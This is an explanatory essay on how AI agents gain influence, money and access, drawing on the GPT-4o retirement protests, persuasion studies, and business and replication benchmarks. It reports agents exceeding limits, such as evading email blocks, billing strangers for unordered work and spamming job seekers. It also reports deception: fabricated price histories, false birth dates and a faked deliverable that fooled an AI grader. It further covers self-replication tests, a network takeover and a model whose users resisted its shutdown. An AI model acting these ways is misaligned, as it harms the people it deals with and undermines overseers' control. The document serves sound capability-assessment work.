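An agent can sometimes get help through influence instead of money. If the office agent has paid every bill on time, the glazier may start work without a deposit. If the agent also writes a popular newsletter about old buildings, a reader who lives nearby may open the door for free. Influence covers at least four things that an agent can gain or lose separately.

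A channel is a way to reach people, such as an account with followers. A reputation is a record of past conduct that others rely on. A relationship is a person's attachment to the agent. A changed belief is something a person now thinks because of the agent.

| Form of influence | If the operator switches the agent off | If another agent takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | The account and its followers remain, though followers drift away if nobody posts | Passes with the login, and some followers leave |
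| Reputation | The record remains, but earns nothing while the agent is off | Passes in part, depending on what customers know |
| Relationship | Pauses, and may resume if someone restarts the same model with its memory | Passes poorly |
| Changed belief | Stays with the person and fades | Stays with the person, and helps the new agent only if the two agents want the same thing |

The assessor can measure how much of a channel's audience stays when someone new takes it over. Suppose 4,000 people open each issue of a newsletter, and 1,500 still open it three months after a stranger takes over. Retention on transfer is 1,500 / 4,000, or about 38%. A reputation is harder to measure this way, because its value depends on whether customers know it has changed hands.

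### When a good name changes hands

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a firm whose only asset is its name, which sums up its reputation. In it, people always buy and sell names if customers can't observe changes of ownership. But the model has no equilibrium (a situation in which nobody would gain by acting differently) where only good sellers buy good names.

An invented example shows why names keep some value and lose some trust. Suppose half of all glaziers are good and fit 90% of windows properly, while the other half are bad and fit 50% properly. A customer who picks a glazier at random has a 70% chance of a proper job. If a glazier has done five proper jobs in a row under one owner, the chance that the glazier is good is 0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵), or 95%, and the customer's chance of a proper job rises to 88%.

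Suppose that 30% of names with this record have been secretly sold since, and that the new owners are as likely to be bad as good. The chance that a good glazier owns the name falls to 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 81%, and the customer can expect a proper job 83% of the time. A newcomer still gains by buying the name, because customers then expect a proper job 83% of the time instead of 70%. These secret sales also cost owners who never sold their names some of their customers' trust.

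A bad glazier has a strong reason to buy a good record, because he would struggle to earn one by working, as a good glazier can. Good glaziers therefore can't simply outbid bad ones. If customers in this example could see every sale, a sold name would be worth nothing, because they would expect 70% from its new owner, as from any newcomer. Real customers might stay anyway if they thought that anyone who pays for a loyal clientele will look after it.

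*Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) presents a later model in which the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, so an owner who plans to sell might keep working well to the end. Filipovich (2000) examined whether the chance to sell a name improves average quality by reducing the temptation to cheat before leaving. In several model economies it did not, and trade in names could make outcomes worse. All these results are theoretical, so they show what can happen when sales are hidden but not how often it does.

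### Ratings for AI agents

A registry of AI agents might list each agent's identifier with ratings from past customers. As in Tadelis's model, customers would see the identifier but not what is behind it. The operator could sell the login. It could also keep the login but switch to a cheaper model or rewrite the system prompt, and the ratings would then describe an agent that no longer runs.

Unlike a human seller, an agent can be copied, so an operator whose agent has earned bad ratings can start an identical copy under a new identifier with no record. A copy of a well-rated agent has the same skill but also starts with no record. A good reputation can therefore be scarcer than the skill behind it, which gives operators a reason to buy one. An operator might also have its copies pose as customers and rate one another. A registration fee or deposit would make new identifiers more expensive,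 but would also burden honest newcomers.

To use such ratings, an assessor needs to know whether the identifier belongs to a person, a company or whoever holds a key, and whether the registry publishes transfers and model changes. Counting the ratings since the last change also helps. If an agent has 200 good ratings but its operator replaced the model last week, perhaps only the three most recent apply to the current agent. The other 197 are still evidence about the operator, for instance about whether it pays refunds.

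### Truth Terminal's followers and gifts

Truth Terminal is an AI agent that received money because of its audience. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it from an open Llama model and let it post on X, where it often posted about an old internet meme called Goatse. The Daily Dot reported in October 2024 that the agent had 63,400 followers and that the investor Marc Andreessen had given it just over $50,000 in bitcoin that July.

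Cryptocurrency traders responded to Truth Terminal's posts by creating a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. They got the chatbot to give them a wallet address and sent nearly two million tokens to it. According to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*, the token's price rose 16-fold in less than two weeks, and all the GOAT in existence was then worth more than $800 million on paper.

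Estimates of Truth Terminal's wealth varied. amistrongeryet, in *So this went viral yesterday*, valued its GOAT tokens at about $300,000 when the total supply was worth $150 million. Daily Dot put the wallet at nearly $500,000, and CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* put its tokens at over $1 million. The changing price could explain most of the disagreement. If Truth Terminal kept the same number of tokens while the total supply's value rose from $150 million to $800 million, its holding would have risen in value from $300,000 to $1.6 million.

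Selling the tokens would probably have brought in much less than their paper value, as it did for the person who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens. Paper values were also unstable: the value of Truth Terminal's holding of another token, SCOOP, fell from over $7 million to $4.4 million within a day.

The gifts are weak evidence that followers are devoted to the agent. The wallet had received more than 300 kinds of token, most without real value. Blockworks compared the wallet to a billboard, because anyone could promote a token by sending some to its address, where people watching the blockchain would see them. Many of the senders may therefore have wanted cheap advertising. An agent with a large audience can attract such gifts even if none of its followers would do a small task for it.

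In late October 2024 Truth Terminal could not sign transactions, so it could not spend any of this money itself. Jakobson reported in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey sold Truth Terminal's Fartcoin tokens privately, on condition that they be "held responsibly". The inventory should therefore list Ayrey as controlling that money, even though headlines suggested that the AI was a millionaire.

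Ayrey told CIP about also shaping the posts, by choosing among branches of the model's text and steering toward the most novel ones. The followers had therefore subscribed to both the model's writing and Ayrey's selection. To find out how much of the audience the model could keep by itself, an assessor could have it post for a month with nobody selecting. If Ayrey had replaced the model without telling the followers, they would have been in the same position as Tadelis's customers.

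Ayrey also reported being persuaded by the model's humour to act on its behalf. An agent that can't sign a payment may gain more from influence over the one person who can than from 63,400 followers.

### How GPT-4o came back and then went

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from ChatGPT. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and within days paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (ITPro, *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*).

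On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did. Business and education customers could use the model inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. Developers can still use two dated versions through OpenAI's programming interface until 14 January 2027, when OpenAI will shut them down.

Two studies of the protest found both practical and emotional reasons for it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them with the language model GPT-4o mini. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the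 continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent.

These posts came from a small, vocal group. Lai's sample had 381 accounts and Wu's had 6,270, averaging about ten posts each. The percentages describe what campaigners wrote and can't show how many GPT-4o users felt the same way.

The switch was also an unplanned test of whether a relationship can transfer to another model. Users kept the same app and account, and their old conversations now continue with newer models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. This was not enough for some users. One person in Lai's study, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai found few posts about moving to another service, and only 2% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives.

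OpenAI (2026) said that much of what people valued could be rebuilt. It said users' feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Campaigners replied that this figure understated demand. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), they argued in a petition that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months, and that free users could not select GPT-4o at all. The objection is fair, but strongly attached subscribers could still have switched back by hand. Most people either became attached to the newer models instead or were never very attached to GPT-4o.

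Wu's count of daily posts was higher around the model's retirement in February than at any point in August, but this larger protest did not bring the model back a second time. Lai had suggested that forcing the change on users helped turn private complaints into a public campaign, because posts with words such as "forced" more often made claims about rights (52% against 15%). However, only 31 posts used such words. Users also had two weeks' notice before the February retirement and still protested more, but by then the campaign was better established and the loss looked permanent, so comparing the two protests can't show whether notice helped.

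A protest's leverage depends on what the operator stands to lose, and the number of posts is a poor measure of that. This could explain why the protests had different results. In an invented example, a service has 10 million subscribers who pay $20 a month, and keeping an old model running costs $1 million a month. If removing the model would make 2% of subscribers cancel, the company would lose $4 million a month and should keep it. Once only 0.1% still use the model, the company would lose $200,000 a month if all of them cancelled, which is less than the cost of keeping it.

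### Whether the attachment was a resource for the model

After the August protest, GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for six more months, so users' attachment kept computing power and an audience available to the model. That attachment fits the definition of a resource because it was outside the model, expanded what the model could do and could be lost. Something can be a resource even if its holder never sought it, like the payment card that the office agent never asked for.

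The attachment was still a limited resource, because GPT-4o had no way to direct it. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations start when a user writes, so the model could not organize its supporters or tell them what to demand. The attachment also benefited OpenAI, which kept subscribers who might have left. An agent with a mailing list and a memory of each reader could do much more with the same attachment, such as ask for money or a place to run. An assessor should therefore consider both how attached people are to an agent and how it can reach them.

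VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports an argument that the model appeared to defend itself through its users. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on human feedback, which rewarded answers that people liked. Those answers made people use it more, and the heaviest users were the most likely to campaign to keep it. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon took the campaign as evidence that the model was unsafe, because it had led people to resist its retirement.

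The model need not have had any such aim, since training could have produced the attachment as a side effect. The consequence for an overseer is similar either way. OpenAI could disable the model in moments, but in August 2025 the backlash from doing so was more than the company would accept. Users' attachment can thus make an agent's other resources harder to take away. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the backlash as grief over a broken attachment rather than a reasoned judgement of lost capability, but grieving users can cancel their subscriptions just as easily as users who have lost a tool.

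OpenAI could restart GPT-4o as long as it keeps the weights, so some of the relationships that ended with the model's retirement could resume. 量子位 reports that the campaign's supporters first asked for the model back, then asked OpenAI to publish the weights or at least promise not to delete them. By 11 October 2026, the main petition had 23,930 signatures, and OpenAI had not responded to these demands. Anthropic, by contrast, committed in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

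### What a conversation changes, and for how long

A model can also change the views of people who have no attachment to it and no earlier contact with it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

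The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than some models thought to be much larger. An August 2024 version moved it by 8.6 points. The two differed only in their later training, so an assessor can't assume that the result of a persuasion test still holds after an update.

Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. Conversation was about 40 to 50% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. An agent that can only post to its followers is therefore probably less persuasive, per person reached, than one that can talk with them.

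Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, with cash prizes for the best humans. The effects on opinion, in points, were these:

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
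| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An operator could therefore make an agent less persuasive by limiting the length and speed of its messages. The number of conversations it can hold at once would need a separate cap.

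Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. Persuasiveness is therefore a different kind of asset from a reputation for honesty, at least in a single conversation with a stranger. An agent that deals with the same people for years has more to lose if they check its claims.

The models also changed what people did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

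Most of the effect on opinion faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. In the 2026 experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

These figures suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then slowly. If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, only about 1% would be left after five months, but about 15% of AI's effect was left after a median of ten months. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues, and the later effect, estimated at 1.9 points, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3.

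Researchers also paid people to take part in these experiments, whereas an agent would normally have to find its own audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that reaching people may matter more for mass persuasion than skill at persuading them. An agent that persuades each listener half as much as another but reaches ten times as many people has five times the total effect. A channel also lets an agent repeat its case as the effect fades, though the experiments did not measure how much repetition would add.

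An overseer can stop such repetition by closing the agent's accounts, but that doesn't remove the beliefs the agent has already spread. Someone has to reach the people affected and persuade them again, and by then they may have acted. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new decision to give, but people had already made the first donations.

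## Estimating what an agent could gain from where it starts

In the charity experiment, participants gave part of their bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI, so the AI's influence produced money. An agent that raised money for itself could spend it on server time or labour, and use those to earn more. The capabilities an agent can reach depend on such exchanges, so an assessor has to list the agent's current resources and also estimate what it could turn them into.

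### How one resource becomes another

An agent can turn influence into money when its followers donate, subscribe or buy something. It can then use the money to hire workers or rent computing power. It can also buy attention through advertising, or earn a recommendation by working for free. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an AI agent that got a stranger to recommend its code-checking service on X in return for a free check.

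An exchange usually loses some value, as when the recipient of Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them for a fraction of their quoted price. It can also fail completely. Suppose the office agent, which writes a newsletter about old buildings, tries to rent a second server with its readers' donations. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes the earlier steps worked.

| Step | Chance of success |
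|---|---|
| Readers donate enough for a month's rent | 80% |
| A payments company lets the agent collect the money | 20% |
| A hosting company rents it a server | 90% |

The chance that the whole chain works is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 14.4%. Making the donations certain would raise this only to 18%, while making the payments account certain would raise it to 72%. The account is the least likely step, so an operator who gives the agent a verified account, even an empty one, makes the agent five times as likely to get the server.

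With real agents, an assessor can look for the step that limits them most by counting what gets through each one. Bottleneck Labs gave seven AI models $300 each, a computer and a bank account, and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 emails, but their websites had only 11 genuine visitors and no customers. A larger email allowance would have added little, because the agents could already reach people easily but struggled to get them to pay. When the agent running on Qwen 3.8 reached its email limit, it still subscribed to another service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it too. It then used the payments company Stripe to bill strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered, because Stripe delivers its invoices by email. Nobody had paid when the experimenters cancelled the invoices.

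A step that is likely to fail protects against an agent only if the agent has no way around it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues, about much larger dangers, that each step in a pathway needs its own evidence and that blocking one step leaves other routes to examine. If a loyal reader has a 50% chance of agreeing to collect the donations for the office agent, and the two routes fail independently, the chance of getting the money by at least one route rises from 20% to 60%, and the chance of getting the server rises to 43%.

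Some agents already handle the later steps with large sums. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) reports that two founders of a biotech company asked an agent to complete a laboratory. The agent coordinates a budget of about $500,000, buys instruments and instructs contractors. The founders had already built two automated labs and recorded what they learned. This is good evidence that an agent can turn money and instructions into equipment and labour, but little evidence about whether an agent could raise the $500,000.

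### Why extra options help in theory

There is a simple mathematical reason to expect resources to be useful. Let S be the set of outcomes an agent can bring about, and let u(x) be how much it values outcome x. If somebody gives the agent further options for free and takes nothing away, the new set S′ contains everything in S. Then

max u(x) over S′ ≥ max u(x) over S

because the best old outcome is still available. If the office agent can get the window replaced for $400 and hears of a second glazier who charges $450, it can ignore the second glazier. If a third charges $350, it saves $50.

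Real resources are rarely free. If finding the third glazier takes $60 of server time, the agent ends up $10 worse off. Other people also respond to what an agent acquires or does, and then S′ no longer contains all of S. In the Bottleneck Labs test, the agent running on Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum, which seemed to widen its options, and emailed them repeatedly. One job seeker complained in a public thread, and the experimenters stopped the run once they knew of the agent's conduct, leaving it with no options.

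The inequality also concerns the best outcome the agent could reach, which may differ from the one it chooses. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had AI models start 15 real businesses. Each business started with $1,000, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). An agent that left the money in the bank would have broken even, but all 15 businesses lost between $18 and $503. A bank account and an advertising budget mostly give an agent that spends badly new ways to lose money.

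An assessor can use the inequality to set an upper limit on what a new resource is worth to an agent. The limit is the improvement in the agent's best outcome, minus what the agent gives up to get the resource. The assessor has to run tests to find out how much of that the agent would actually gain.

### When an agent can pay its own way

For an agent that has to buy its own computing power, the most important test is whether it earns more than it spends. Qu and colleagues write the condition for a chosen period, such as a day or a week, as

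E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(hosting) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

E[R] is expected revenue, the average the agent would earn over many such periods. The costs on the right are for running the model (inference), using outside tools and services, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work.

In an invented example, an agent spends $55 a day: $30 on inference, $8 on tools, $6 on hosting, $1 on transactions and $10 on retries. It tries 20 jobs a day and earns $100 for each one that a client accepts. If clients accept 2.5% of its work, it earns 20 × 0.025 × $100 = $50 a day on average and slowly runs out of money. If they accept 5%, it earns $100 a day on average and has $45 left over. It breaks even at 2.75%, so a small difference between low success rates can determine whether it needs a sponsor.

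An assessor who watches only briefly can easily mistake one agent for the other. The weaker agent gets at least one job accepted on about 40% of days and makes a profit on each of those days, while the stronger agent earns nothing on about 36% of days. The stronger agent also has no income in about one three-day stretch in 22, and it needs at least $165 in reserve to get through one. An assessor should therefore look at savings as well as average profit, and at weeks of accounts rather than a day's.

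An agent that meets the condition has reached the second of Qu and colleagues' four levels of independence. Agents at the fourth level can already copy themselves, and they also revise their own strategies, tools and code as conditions change. Each copy has running costs, so the higher levels need the same surplus. Qu and colleagues consider fully independent agents a near-term possibility, but acknowledge limited evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions.

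Their examples show how close an agent's earnings can be to its running costs. One agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The model MiniMax M2.5 can reportedly run for about a dollar an hour in some set-ups, or $168 a week. These are different systems, and nobody has shown that MiniMax M2.5 could have written the posts that earned the $200.

An agent can also run at a loss if somebody else pays. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, placed groups of six agents in simulated worlds where each agent dropped out when its "energy" balance reached zero. The agents started with 38 units, paid 3 a day plus 0.08 for every call to the model, and earned 14, 22 or 34 units for solving a cybersecurity puzzle. Across the 12 main worlds, they earned 944 units. Their charges at those prices came to about 3,800 units, so they earned roughly a quarter of their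 costs and relied mainly on their starting balances.

The agents also helped one another. Of 34 gifts and loans to agents that could not afford the next daily charge, 32 were large enough to cover it. In another world, where there was no paid work, the agents talked and voted but transferred nothing. This is weak evidence that agents need something to earn before they start to trade, because it comes from only one world. Outside simulations, agents are more likely to get this help from an operator who finds them useful or entertaining, or from admirers like those who sent tokens to Truth Terminal.

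### What agents earn from freelance work

The Remote Labor Index measures how much real freelance work AI agents can do to a professional standard. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it contains 240 projects, collected from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a human 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the mean cost was $632.60. For each project, three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it.

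In 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest scores: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. Success did not become rarer as projects got longer, so the length of a job is a poor guide to whether an agent could sell the result. Agents still failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

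These scores allow a rough break-even calculation. The table shows each success rate multiplied by the mean project cost, alongside the maximum the testers let the agent spend on a project.

| Agent | Success rate | Average earned per attempt | Spending cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $40 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $53 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

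The best model has the highest revenue but also needs the largest budget, so it isn't clearly the closest to covering its costs. These estimates are rough. Real costs are lower because agents often finished without reaching the cap. But revenue is lower too if agents succeed mainly on cheap projects. At the median price of $200, Fable 5 would earn only $32 per attempt. An agent that could predict which projects it would fail could skip them and do much better than any row shows.

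The sum also assumes that all the work comes from clients who have already decided to hire the agent. The index excludes projects that involve direct contact with clients, but a freelancer also has to find clients, agree on what they want and collect the fee. Brand and Burnham (2026) examined this index and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on the tests to go along with real usefulness, but find the tasks so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole digital job.

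Results on research work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score roughly the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. That level may be enough for an estimate of earnings, since clients buy plenty of work that falls below the standard expected of permanent employees.

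### What agents earn from running a business

Agents look like good earners in simulated shops. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the site, finds suppliers, negotiates by email and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and deliveries can arrive late. The score is the money in its account at the end. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428. The record has risen by about $822 a month. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, about four times the leader's score.

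The score leaves out the cost of using the model, which writes 60 to 100 million tokens (word fragments) in a run. At a hypothetical price of $25 per million, that output would cost $1,500 to $2,500. The leading models would still make a profit, but a model that finished the year with $2,000 might not.

Some of the simulated profit came from behaviour that would be harder to repeat with real suppliers, who could stop delivering or go to court. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. The simulation also provides the customers, whose purchases depend on the price, the season and the weather. The agents therefore don't have to find customers, which is the step at which the Bottleneck Labs agents failed.

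Agents have mostly lost money with real customers. The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs test had no revenue, apart from $5 that one paid itself. They spent about $360 of their own money, and the experimenters spent about $2,800 on inference. Most chose to sleep for more than half of the 72 hours. AI Engineer (2026) reproduces a post in which Andon Labs says Gemini 3.1 Pro ran a café in Stockholm for two months, spent $15,000 with suppliers and took in $9,000. The model ordered too much and was easy to fool.

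Make Me a Million-Bench, from December 2026, is the most informative of these tests because it used newer models and recorded where the money went. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses for 77 hours. Andon Labs gave every business a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and a way to take payments. It forbade unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

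| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra lost the least money because it did the least. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and, according to Faisal, turned away customers it could have served. A ranking by profit therefore puts Astra, which sold nothing, above Fable 5.2, which made almost every sale. Fable 5.2's result matters more for judging what an agent could gain.

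Fable 5.2 took in $698 and lost $1,013 over its five businesses, so it spent about $1,711. It was weakest at turning visitors into buyers. All its sales came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of clicks led to a purchase, against about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same spending and average sale, it would have taken in about $1,642 and lost only $69, not counting the cost of inference and of serving the extra customers.

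### Gaining accounts and access

An agent needs accounts before it can earn anything. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tested whether models could carry out the separate steps of copying themselves without permission, including obtaining money and computing power. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 task groups, but on only 9 for the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent servers from cloud providers but struggled with the identity checks that many financial services require.

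Those models are now several generations old, and a newer model's success on a check can depend on whether it will lie. In Make Me a Million-Bench, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. An assessor who saw only that Fable 5.2 and Astra had failed to open an account might wrongly conclude that they lacked the skill.

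An agent might also break into systems it can't sign up for. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The Institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

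The Institute ran the test with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do under those conditions, but it doesn't measure how likely a customer's agent, with its safeguards on, would be to break into a company's network while security staff are watching.

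### How test conditions mislead

Most of these tests make an agent look more capable in some respects and less capable in others.

| Test | What may inflate the result | What may lower the result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Clear briefs, and no need to find clients | A cap on spending |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Customers who arrive without advertising | No choice of a better business |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Accounts that the agent did not have to open | Only 77 hours, and no unsolicited messages |
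| The Institute's network test | No defenders, and extra starting access | None reported |

How testers run a model can matter as much as the task. For its latest results, the Center for AI Safety let agents work for up to 24 hours per project on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The Center made these changes so that a weak set-up would not understate what the models can do. Scores rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, but because the models and the set-up both improved, we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed. An assessor who tests an agent with a basic set-up should expect someone with a better one to get more out of the same model.

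Grading can also err in the other direction, by overstating an agent's success. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models, but it then overrated newer ones. It gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human graders, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a proper view of its crude 3D model, which a judge could notice only by opening the model. In the break-even table, using the AI judge's figure would raise GPT-5.5's earnings from $40 per attempt to $113, so an agent that earns less than its $50 cap would appear to earn more than twice the cap.

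Most of these tests also leave out human partners. The Irish Times quotes an investor, Helena Gagern, who has seen start-ups make tens of millions of dollars in their first year without venture capital, at a time when founders use agents for almost every role. People supply those businesses with legal identity, contacts and a sense of what customers want. During Make Me a Million-Bench, Astra asked for human help 21 times, but none was available. An agent that loses money alone could be very profitable with one willing person, so an assessor should estimate its gains both with and without a partner.

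### When to assess an agent again

An estimate of what an agent could gain goes out of date when someone gives the agent something new. Sharkey and colleagues recommend that any decision to expand an AI system's affordances go through an audit first. Affordances grow when the developer gives the system new tools, releases it to more people, removes a guardrail or lets it learn while connected to the internet. A new system prompt can also require another audit.

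Sharkey and colleagues would have developers expand access to an AI system in stages, with an audit before each one. Trusted researchers would get the system before the public does and estimate its absolute capabilities while its affordances are still small. Audits would become more demanding as either capabilities or affordances increase.

A firm that adjusts its agent's tools each week would find it impractical to audit every change. It could closely examine any change that helps the agent get past a step where it has been failing, and check the others briefly. For example, raising the office agent's card limit from $100 to $120 hardly changes what it can achieve, but giving it a verified payments account makes it five times as likely to get the second server.

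The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a similar view of tools. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, for developers of the most advanced models, lists a model's affordances among the sources of risk to consider, including access to tools, computing power and physical systems. It suggests that a change in affordances could be one trigger for a lighter evaluation between full assessments. It also expects developers to test a model with scaffolding and tools like those it will have in use, so an unusually weak set-up should have less effect on the results. The code places these duties on the model's developer, so a business that later connects the model to its bank account still has to make its own assessment.

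Reassessment matters most when an agent is safe mainly because it can't do much. On 20 October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended aims was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A conclusion that rests on limited capability can be wrong for the next model even if its aims are no worse, and a routine software update can give the office agent a new model.

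## A worked assessment: the San Francisco shop run by an AI

Luna, an AI agent that manages a gift shop in San Francisco, has been through several such updates. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, opened the shop on 1 April 2026 and named it Andon Market. It sells candles, books, games and art prints. Customers, workers and reporters have described the shop, so an assessor doesn't have to rely only on accounts from the company or the agent.

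According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna started on Claude Sonnet 4.6. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that it was running on Claude Fable 5 in July, and The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.8 in August. The name Luna therefore covers several models, so an assessor should record the date and the model beside everything Luna did.

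### What Andon Labs gave Luna

Andon Labs gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Customers order by talking to Luna on a corded phone. *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* (bzh.life) reports that Luna also found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review.

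According to Fortune (2026), each of Andon Labs' businesses has a lead agent with sub-agents for buying, customer messages and logistics. It is simplest to count the sub-agents as part of Luna, since one company runs them all for one purpose.

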